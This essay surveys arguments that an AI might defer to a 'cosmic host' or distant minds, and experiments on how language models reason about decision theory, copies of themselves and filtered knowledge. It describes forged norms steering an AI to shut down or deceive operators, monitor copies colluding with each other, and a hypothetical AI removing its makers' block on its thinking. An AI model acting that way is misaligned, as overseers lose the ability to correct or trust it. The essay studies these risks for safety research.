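The host may care less about what an AI wants than about how well it cooperates, which Bostrom thinks could depend on how easily the AI's goals can be satisfied. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued every extra galaxy equally would be indifferent between these options, and would have much more reason to fight for the rest of the universe. Engineers might also find it easier to give an AI modest goals than to align it fully with what humans want.

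If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that want everything, the host has a reason to hope that we succeed. But Bostrom also describes a case in which it might hope that we fail. If alignment failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, they may welcome another one. The goal would have to be impersonal, such as maximising paperclips, because an AI that wants a high reward for itself gains nothing from a second AI that wants the same for itself. An AI that deferred to this host would be disastrous for humans, even though it would be a good cosmic citizen.

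### Critch's society of civilisations

Critch also expects distant civilisations to have norms, which he thinks matter more than bargains between any two of them. In stories about such bargains, each side often simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. *Acausal normalcy* argues that civilisations can avoid this by reasoning about each other instead, which takes much less computing power. Critch cites a theorem called Payor's Lemma to show that this reasoning doesn't have to go on forever.

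Let x be the statement "both civilisations keep the norm". Suppose each has a policy of keeping the norm if it can prove that "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If x is provable, the weaker statement "if x is provable, then x is true" is provable too.
2. In that case, their policies make both civilisations keep the norm, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove that if x is provable, then x is true.
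4. This is exactly what each civilisation needed to prove, so both keep the norm.

Neither civilisation has simulated the other, but step 2 uses both policies, so each must already know the other's. The lemma doesn't show how either could find it out.

Critch thinks a civilisation should produce what this wider society values, because many others may then reward it at once. He expects widely shared norms to concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent before crossing it. Under such a norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations beyond our causal reach should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. A superintelligence that tricked an AI on Earth into making giant crystals would presumably break this norm.

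In a follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch explains how very different civilisations could identify the same norms. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris, but not where, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to choose the obvious place. The same reasoning applies if members of every kind of civilisation have to call stealing either good or bad, and all of them are trying to give the same answer. A short argument for "bad" is that groups of any size find it hard to plan if others keep taking their resources, and there is no comparably simple argument for "good". Everyone can expect the others to notice this, so they settle on "bad".

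Simple arguments can mislead, though. In one of Critch's examples, 20% of the population would call something bad for a simple reason, 10% would call it good for a simple reason, and 70% would call it good for a reason too complicated for us to understand. We might wrongly guess that the shared answer is "bad". A civilisation can also recognise a norm without following it. One that robs its neighbours could still predict that the shared answer is "stealing is bad".

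If Critch is right, an AI could identify some of these norms without modelling any particular alien in detail, and so avoid most of the risk of simulating a hostile or suffering mind. But such norms would add little to ordinary ethics, as Critch accepts. He concludes that AI safety remains a priority for the usual reasons. He strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, since humans often break them.

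Wei Dai, commenting on *Acausal normalcy*, asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their values into a single goal. Critch answered that merging is risky because one party might have altered itself to have hugely exaggerated preferences so that the merged goal favours it, so civilisations would need norms about whom to merge with and how. Dai also suggested that most members of this society might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations built by accident. Such AIs might well respect one another's boundaries but would have little reason to adopt norms that protect creatures like us.

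### Encounters in the distant future

Magnus Vinding argues in *Cosmic AI safety* that designers should think about how their AI might affect other civilisations, whether or not those civilisations share any norms. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and life may be able to arise for hundreds of billions of years more, so we may be early. If aliens expand visibly, an AI from Earth would probably meet several other powers eventually, but if they expand quietly, a single power might already control our part of space. An AI designed only to protect humans might handle these encounters badly, and Vinding thinks they could conceivably matter more than anything else we influence.

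He admits that it is unclear how anyone could improve the outcome, and mainly recommends research and a considerate attitude towards other civilisations. One reader doubted that we would ever find evidence strong enough to show whether our influence makes things better or worse. Vinding replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the considerations balanced exactly. Even if he is right, a slight imbalance is a poor basis for changing how an AI works now. His argument gives the designers of a Sovereign a reason to make it good at dealing with other civilisations, but a task AI has very little reason to think about them, since its jobs will end long before any such meeting.

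### How norms could form, and why they might not

*What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) argues that Bostrom's argument depends on a series of assumptions, each of which relies on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense that we can reason about. At least some of them must be able to coordinate over vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance that all of them hold would be about 17%.

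The essay questions whether the first assumption holds for all intelligent life. Octopuses are clever and have dexterous arms, but they have never needed anything like a radio telescope. Alien minds could likewise be well suited to their surroundings without reasoning in ways we would recognise. Some advanced civilisations might also have no wish to influence anyone else. They might hide from rivals, or shut down most of their activity for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computing is more efficient. Those that shut down might later reject whatever the others agreed in the meantime. If the host is only a small minority of advanced civilisations, its norms have a weaker moral claim on us, although ignoring them could still be dangerous.

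The essay then considers three ways in which norms could form:

| Route | How norms would form | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Civilisations of similar strength meet, trade or fight, and learn what to expect of one another | One side dominates, or messages take so long that they interact only once |
| Influence | Strong civilisations shape what happens in regions they don't govern, through policies settled in advance | Conquest takes less effort than influence, or nobody can make believable promises across interstellar distances |
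| Acausal coordination | Civilisations that never meet choose the same policies because they reason alike | They use different decision theories, or their reasoning is too different for their choices to be linked |

Contact and influence are the more familiar routes to shared norms, but they work only among civilisations that can physically affect one another. A code that covered minds beyond the observable universe would have to come from acausal coordination, which the essay describes as the most speculative route. As with ECL, it is doubtful because agents with different values may not make similar decisions.

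The essay leaves out simulators and other universes, though it acknowledges that they might matter more than everything it covers. It defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to keep. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, the essay calls that domination. By this definition, a lone simulator's wishes would not be norms. An AI in the simulation might be wise to comply with them, but Bostrom's comparisons with good neighbours and good citizens would not fit.

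Even a superintelligence may be unable to tell by thought alone whether a host exists. The essay suggests that it could need evidence, such as results from searches for alien signals. As a compromise, designers could give cosmic norms a small weight in an AI's decisions and increase it as evidence for a host accumulates. Giving these norms any weight may be difficult with today's language models, which in the essay's early tests tended to keep favouring human interests even when told to take the host seriously.

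### Counterfeit wishes

An AI that defers to the host receives no message from it that it can check, so it has to act on its own estimate of what the host wants. Anyone who can change that estimate can change what the AI does. Bostrom says that, in the limiting case, a superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it came to think the host preferred this. He sees this as a safeguard for the host, but it would also let an enemy switch off the AI with a convincing enough argument, even if no host existed.

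A forger could be a person who fills the AI's training text with plausible essays about cosmic norms. It could also be a single distant mind, like the one that worried Critch, that exaggerates its own preferences so that they dominate the AI's estimate of what the host wants. An AI that already wanted to escape its operators' control might even deceive itself into concluding that older civilisations would approve.

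High stakes make forgery easier, just as a large enough reward could sway a misaligned AI that was almost sure nobody was testing it. Suppose an AI that maximises expected value believes that a genuine wish would matter a million times as much as the harm of obeying a fake one. It will then obey any wish that it thinks has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help, because the forger makes no threat and only appeals to the AI's desire to be a good citizen.

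A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* supposed that anyone who tries to exploit shared norms automatically loses the cooperation of those who keep them. The prospect of losing that cooperation might discourage some distant forgers, but it would not deter a person on Earth who has no interest in joining a society of civilisations.

Designers could reduce the danger by letting cosmic norms add to an AI's restrictions but never remove one that its makers have set. The AI might then decline to seize a lifeless planet because older civilisations would probably object, but it could not use their supposed wishes to justify deceiving its operators. A forger could only make the AI do less, which would rarely be serious for a task AI, since its operators could usually finish the job in some other way. But a Sovereign that was protecting people could cause a catastrophe if it stopped. Its makers would have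 to exclude such cases from the rule, or have it defer only to norms that rest on short arguments that humans can check for themselves, such as Critch's case against stealing.

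## What language models do with these arguments

Language models can already discuss Bostrom's cosmic host and take sides on Newcomb's problem. Researchers have tested whether written instructions can make a model give more weight to the host's preferences, which decision theory models favour, and how they treat an opponent that supposedly thinks as they do. No model in these tests came to believe in a real distant mind by its own reasoning and then acted on that belief. The prompt introduces the host, the Newcomb problems are hypothetical, and the opponent is another language model on Earth. All the models came out before mid-August 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

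### Instructions to respect a cosmic host

The March 2026 project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tests whether a constitution, a document of principles for an AI to follow, can make a model side with the host. The researchers started from 37 clauses modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Six delegates with different moral outlooks, including a Kantian and a representative of the cosmic host, proposed changes to each clause. Language models wrote most of the text and combined the proposals into two versions of the constitution, one for an AI that thinks the host is 10% likely to exist and one for an AI that thinks it is 90% likely.

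The researchers put these constitutions into the prompts of Gemini, Claude, GPT and several open models, and gave each model 30 moral dilemmas. One answer to each dilemma put human welfare first, another did most to reduce suffering, and a third matched what the host would want. Language models had written the dilemmas too, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Most models answered the full set three times.

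Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for two Claude Opus models and at most 11% for two GPT models. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's rate to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it to about 3%. So Gemini responded to the probability the constitution gave the host, not just to the mention of a host. But even with the 90% constitution, Gemini ranked the host's answer last more often (53% of the time) than first.

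Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host, equivalent to changing its answer in about one of the 30 dilemmas. Gemini moved 17 points, equivalent to about five. Repeating the same dilemmas three times reduces the noise in these figures, but doesn't show how the models would do on new ones.

The three Claude models responded to the 90% constitution in quite different ways. The table gives the change in how often each chose each kind of answer, in percentage points:

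| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 became much less focused on humans, but mostly turned to reducing suffering. One reason may be that the constitution also makes preventing severe suffering a strict priority. In a dilemma called the Empathy Engine, keeping a machine running would help cosmic cooperation but make trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models favoured the host's answer until they received the constitution, then switched to stopping the suffering.

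When the open model Qwen3 could reason at length, it switched away from the answer that supposedly served the host, and it used the logic of cosmic cooperation to justify the switch. Its stated reason was that if similar agents across possible worlds all accepted suffering as a side effect, they would destroy the basis for cooperating with one another. Without extended reasoning, the model did not switch. This is only one dilemma, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

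### Taking the aliens out

Gemini might have been responding to the decision theory in the constitution or just to its talk of aliens. To separate the two, the researchers wrote another constitution that doesn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare. It asks the model to think about which policy would be best for similar agents to share, and to keep its commitments. Gemini 3 Pro moved even further towards the host's answers under this constitution. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the same:

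| Constitution | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a cosmic host | +17 | +12 |
| Decision theory only | +25 | +26 |

The gap between the two constitutions is hard to interpret because the second one also leaves out the strict priority on preventing suffering. At least four dilemmas are especially sensitive to that priority, and four dilemmas are worth 13 points, more than Gemini 3 Pro's extra 8. But the missing priority can't explain the whole 25 points, because the model also lacked that instruction when it answered without a constitution. Perhaps any long and solemn document about agents and policies would have had some effect. A constitution with the same length and structure but subtly scrambled reasoning would test this. If Gemini moved just as far, the decision theory would not be the cause.

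If the decision theory is the cause, banning a topic may leave in place the reasoning that makes the topic matter. The dilemmas themselves still described cosmic situations, so a way of reasoning that favoured the host's answer was enough, even if Gemini's instructions never mentioned a host. A designer who deleted every reference to aliens from an AI's instructions could get the same result the first time a user asked about them.

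The experiment didn't test a stricter ban that would keep the AI from thinking about distant minds at all. Such a ban would have to work every time. Designers could instead try to remove the policy reasoning, but an AI needs some reasoning of this kind to keep useful bargains with agents that can predict it, like the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

Results from other models support this interpretation less. Claude Opus 4.6 barely moved under either constitution. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 moved 20 points towards the host under the decision-theory constitution and 7 under the cosmic one. But on separate questions about Newcomb-like problems, the cosmic constitution made it favour causal decision theory (CDT) more, which is the opposite of what that constitution's reasoning implies. The model may have been matching words rather than following the argument.

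The researchers also let Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 talk to each other. Without a constitution, none of them brought up acausal cooperation. When they talked freely under the 90% constitution, they began with a range of cosmic themes but mostly drifted back to how institutions should govern AI. In a two-way debate, Claude Opus 4.1, which was instructed to be slightly sympathetic to the host, gave up its position after little more than twenty turns. Current models don't seem to gravitate towards the subject, at least in conversations like these.

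In a discussion of the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly stated that the document expressed high confidence in the host. When the other two models quoted the actual wording, Gemini replied that they had made up a more comforting version. It made the same mistake in a second run, but the researchers couldn't reproduce it later and haven't ruled out a fault in their code. If the mistake was real, designers who want to give cosmic norms a small weight in an AI's decisions can't assume that the model will use the probability they give it.

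### Understanding a theory and favouring it

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that tests a model's understanding of decision theory separately from its own preferences. Capability questions have correct answers. One might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a version of Newcomb's problem. Attitude questions ask what the agent should do in cases where the theories disagree. The set has since grown into DTBench (the Decision Theory Benchmark), with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Many involve an agent that deals with accurate predictors of its behaviour or with copies of itself.

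Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. So the best models almost always know what each theory recommends.

Language models have more difficulty judging arguments. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines DTBench with two other tests and is meant for subjects where nobody can check the final answer. One test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The other, which counts for 60% of the index, has models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares their ratings with those of human experts. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6.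 The highest achievable score is probably about 91.

This gap matters for a policy of letting an AI think about distant minds once it reasons soundly. An AI can know what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends and still misjudge whether distant agents decide as it does, or whether a cosmic host has any norms. DTBench doesn't test that judgement. The argument-rating test comes closer, but one researcher rated almost all of the arguments and only some had a second rater, so a low score could partly reflect disagreement with her. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the argument-rating test's ceiling around August 2027.

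Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to favour EDT over CDT, as Oesterheld's team first reported in 2024. The team compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall skill still helped to predict its attitude after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario. They were testing whether all models lean equally towards EDT, with weaker ones answering more randomly because they misunderstand the questions.

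Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory (EDT) more favourably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports the same link and also finds that both skill and agreement with EDT rise when a model reasons for longer.

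The correlation between DTBench skill and a preference for non-CDT answers is strongest among Anthropic's models, at 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight line). It is 0.55 among OpenAI's models and about 0.8 across all models. But among Anthropic's main models, the preference is just as closely correlated with release date, so anything else that changed from one model to the next could also explain it. For instance, newer models might have been trained on more text from LessWrong, where most people who discuss Newcomb's problem favour taking one box.

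"More favourable to EDT" may also be the wrong description. Most of the attitude questions can't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical theories, because the two usually agree. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 100 of them, it chose what it took to be the FDT answer. These included all 90 in which it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and 10 of the 12 in which it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT. No human expert checked whether it had applied FDT correctly.

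One of the 12 cases is a version of the termite letter, in which paying $100 million would be evidence of having avoided a scandal costing $150 million. EDT recommends paying, but Mythos 5 refused, using the updateless argument that a policy of refusing keeps most such letters from arriving. An AI that reasoned this way about imagined blackmailers would be much harder to exploit than one that followed EDT. But Mythos 5 also recognised the puzzle, recalled that the paper it came from recommends refusing, and noted that this was the expected answer. It might do worse with a threat that nobody has written about.

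Claude Opus 4.7 showed less sign of following FDT. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT couldn't explain the disagreement there. An updateless theory clearly gives a different answer from ordinary EDT on only two of the questions.

A model's stated view can depend on the prompt. When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts. But in a test of philosophical opinions, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then switched to one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. Some of its answers apparently reflect its estimate of what others believe, so they are a poor guide to what it would do when a decision had consequences.

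### Games against a similar opponent

How models treat copies of themselves matters well before any AI deals with distant minds. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with one another without communicating. Using one copy to monitor another could therefore be risky, because the monitor might overlook a fault on the assumption that other copies would do the same for it.

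Kundu and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma to test cooperation. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told a model that its opponent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, that both players wanted as many points as possible for themselves, and that the opponent had the same information. They tried eleven levels of similarity from 0% to 100% and collected ten answers at each.

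When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every recent model defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, but it never cooperated when the opponent was supposedly identical. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose almost at random.

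A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the model with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when

b > 1/2

Many models reasoned this way. A few instead assumed that an opponent who didn't copy them would do the opposite. Defecting then earns b + 3(1 − b), and cooperating is better only when b is above 75%. The six models settled on cooperation at 60% to 80%, which is roughly what a mixture of the two assumptions would produce. GPT 5.4 mini usually treated its opponent's choice as something it couldn't influence, as in CDT, and so defected even against a perfect match.

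The models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the calculation unchanged, made no real difference to their choices. When the researchers gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the first calculation's threshold fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity. This is good evidence that the models were weighing the payoffs, though some cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

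Kindness doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. A language model checked the players' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own points was an important justification at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Hofstadter's reasoning, in which your choice is evidence of what similar players will do, became steadily more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of responses. The models were cooperating for much the same reason that agents would help distant agents under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

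ECL involves vast numbers of agents, however, and the models found it much harder to cooperate in larger groups. In a game with three players, each could keep one point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before the players divided it equally. A contributor gets back half a point from their own contribution, plus half a point for each of the others who contributes. If each of the other two copies the player with probability b and otherwise keeps their point, contributing is better when

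0.5 + b > 1

which again requires b to be above one half. Models that followed the calculation should have cooperated about as readily as before, but they cooperated much less. An AI that cooperates with a single copy of itself won't necessarily extend the same reasoning to a universe full of strangers.

Training can also change how a model reasons about its copies. In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers gave each of 16 attempts the average score it would have earned against the other 15. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07. The training therefore strengthens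 defection, even though all 16 would get 1 if they all cooperated.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the games to produce this effect, and developers are unlikely to train their products on anything so direct. But the experiment shows that a model's views on decision theory can change as a side effect of learning to win games. A designer who wants a finished AI to have a particular decision theory can't rely on greater capability to produce it.

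The most worrying results from Kundu and colleagues concern what the models accepted as evidence of similarity. The researchers told the models that the similarity scores came from particular tests, including ones on moral dilemmas, personality and Newcomb-like problems, but the choice of test made little difference. When the scores supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated them as meaningless. Even then, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the random score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

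An AI that reasons correctly from a similarity score can still make bad decisions if it accepts the score too easily. Somebody could make it cooperate by inventing a high score. People can check such a claim about two systems on Earth by comparing what the systems do, but nobody can check a claim about how similarly an alien in another universe thinks.

Models also misjudged how similar they were to each other. Five models answered questions from four tests, then each read the others' answers and explanations and rated how similar the others were to it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, their answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. They averaged 1.02 points each, barely above the 1 point they would get if everyone always defected. When the score came from their own ratings, which put their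 similarity much higher, they averaged 1.62. Overestimating similarity raised their scores in this game because the other models did it too.

Overestimating its similarity to other agents would do more harm if an AI were deciding whether to help distant ones. In Nguyen and Aldred's model of ECL, helping is worthwhile only if the AI's choice provides at least about a third as much evidence about what agents with other values will do as about what agents that share its values will do. The AI can't observe those agents, so it has to imagine how they reason, and it would write all of their arguments itself. If models overestimate their similarity to other systems after reading those systems' explanations, they could easily do the same after reading explanations they wrote themselves.

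## Whether an AI can be kept from such thoughts

An AI's makers might respond to mistakes like these by preventing it from modelling distant minds at all. Yudkowsky calls this kind of restriction an "epistemic exclusion", in which the AI doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. If the exclusion is stable, the AI also doesn't want to model that part better.

The main obstacle is that most facts are linked to many others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. To predict your electricity bill correctly, it might build something that functions as a model of the basement but isn't labelled as one. Similarly, an AI mathematician that must never learn whether 333 is prime would find out if it multiplied 3 by 111.

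Distant minds should be easier to leave out. As Arbital points out, we see no aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. Yudkowsky also notes that the exclusion may not have to be perfect. An AI can know that aliens might exist and still be fairly safe if it never works out what any of them would want from it.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

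The best evidence on keeping a language model ignorant comes from research on dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest version of their filter dropped every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining text.

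The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of test about the missing biology, and they lost no measurable skill in other subjects. The filtering still substantially hindered relearning after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model only to the level of an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.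 Both methods worked better on larger models.

A developer could filter out the simulation argument, Roko's basilisk and every essay on acausal trade in the same way. But while the biology questions are about things that somebody had to discover in a laboratory, an AI can arrive at the idea of a distant simulator just by thinking. It needs only a few premises, such as that the universe may be very large, that computers might run minds, and that agents can predict one another. To remove those, developers would have to drop much of cosmology, computer science and game theory, and probably most religious texts too, because these are full of unseen powers that know what people will do and reward or punish them for it.

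O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. An argument that rests on common premises is in some ways more like such a tendency than like a fact about a virus.

Models trained only on old text give some idea of how much an AI can work out that is missing from its training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. Given a few example programs, it can write very simple ones in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after its cutoff. In one case it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It can also give some details of the Second World War, because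 the filter missed some later text.

Models have mostly failed to make bigger conceptual leaps. The Chinese news report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it some of the observations and thought experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. Most of the time, it only imitated the language of old physics.

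These failures don't show that filtering would work on a powerful AI. The models are small, and according to the same news report, an AI disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026 that had stood for 80 years. The simulation argument is also much easier to work out than general relativity, since it takes one fraction and some estimates of computing power. Levine and colleagues built talkie partly to test whether a model can reach ideas that came after its cutoff. Its training text predates both Newcomb's problem and the simulation argument, so somebody could ask it why we have heard from no other civilisations and see whether it comes up with either.

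Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing material later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given passages containing the answers. Similarly, an AI with a search engine could look up the simulation argument, and an astronomer's question might contain it. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up, stopped the models from using the passages. But no model withstood both passages and retraining together. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a filtered subject from the few samples that slip through.

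### What a filtered model loses

Leaving out a subject also removes good advice about it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Two of the models got extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text and matched some of the scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

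| Training text | Scenarios that the extra documents matched | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. All four models then went through the same further training in safety and helpfulness. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model given extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it already recognises.

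The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, and none of it was about aliens. Still, it suggests that developers could protect an AI better by showing it how to handle a distant blackmailer than by never mentioning one. When Claude Mythos 5 refused to pay in a version of the termite letter, it recalled a paper that recommends refusing. If its developers had filtered out that paper, it would have had to work out the answer itself.

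### Declining the subject and watching for it

Developers could instead let a model learn about distant minds and train it to decline to discuss them. This would stop most users from leading it into the subject by accident. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that people can often get round refusal training with cleverly written prompts, so a determined user could still raise the subject. Erasing the knowledge after training is also unreliable, because further training can often recover it.

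A model that declines to talk about something can still use what it knows. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports a similar problem when a modern model is prompted to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. Later knowledge still influences its answers, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. An AI told to ignore simulators might likewise avoid mentioning them but still let the possibility that they exist influence a decision.

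Refusal training and data filtering work better together. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical words declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. They suggest that a model can easily distinguish a subject it was trained on from one it wasn't.

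Some of these methods also suit a temporary ban. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes attempts to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a neural network during training, so that developers can remove that part. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add filtered material back without training a new model from scratch, and they suggest giving the full version only to trusted users. An AI company could do the same with decision theory, keeping most knowledge of distant minds out of all but a few research copies of a model.

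A monitor that reads the AI's reasoning could catch ideas the AI comes up with by itself in the middle of a job, which filters and refusals miss. Filtering might even make the monitor's work easier. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give a monitor more evidence. However, monitoring visible reasoning is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

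### An AI that models no minds in detail

The most thorough restriction is Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie", a task AI that may use only approved, simple models of any mind. It could be brilliant at engineering and chemistry while knowing very little about people, other AIs or itself. If the restriction worked, the AI could not simulate a hostile alien or a suffering one, and it would be worse at manipulating its programmers and improving itself.

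Arbital describes two ways to build an AI that avoids such thoughts. In the first, the AI monitors its own thinking and diverts any problem that might lead it to model a mind. This requires a reliable test for such problems, and the AI must have no incentive to get round it. In the second, the AI can't improve itself and its makers fully understand how it works. They must approve each new subject before the AI models it, and they never approve distant superintelligences. But people would have trouble keeping up if the AI asked for permission to model something new every second.

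There is no experimental evidence for either design, and today's leading systems are about as far from them as possible. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so it gets good at modelling minds before it gets good at the things a behaviorist genie would do. The restriction would also make an AI much less useful, because an AI that can't model people can't help much with working out what they value, or even with understanding exactly what its operators meant by a command. One commenter on Arbital would find it shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, unless the world had become extremely well coordinated. Developers wouldn't have to accept that loss if they only wanted to keep an AI from modelling distant minds, because they could leave its models of humans as they are and restrict only its models of aliens and simulators.

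### Whether a capable AI would remove the block

Even a restriction that works at first might not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose only job is to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. Its makers have given it kind values and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. It has been improving itself and is now slightly cleverer than they are.

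The AI reads *True Names*, a science-fiction story by Vernor Vinge in which hackers hunt a mysterious bandit whose slow replies suggest he may be signalling from outside Earth. It realises that its position is similar, because it has no direct proof that its makers are who they seem to be. People can take each other's humanity partly on trust because their minds are alike, but the AI's mind is different from theirs, so it has to check. While checking, it finds that it can't think about how distant superintelligences relate to its values.

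The obvious explanation for the block is that the AI's makers put it there to protect the AI. But the same block would also suit an alien mind that had already taken control of the AI and was posing as its makers. The AI cares about real humans, so it feels obliged to rule this out, and it can do so only by removing the block. After that, it has only the defences against distant minds that it builds for itself. The essay concludes that developers should work on a "logical immune system", meaning the AI's ability to resist manipulation by minds it imagines, though its author admits to having no idea how to do this and to generalising from one scenario.

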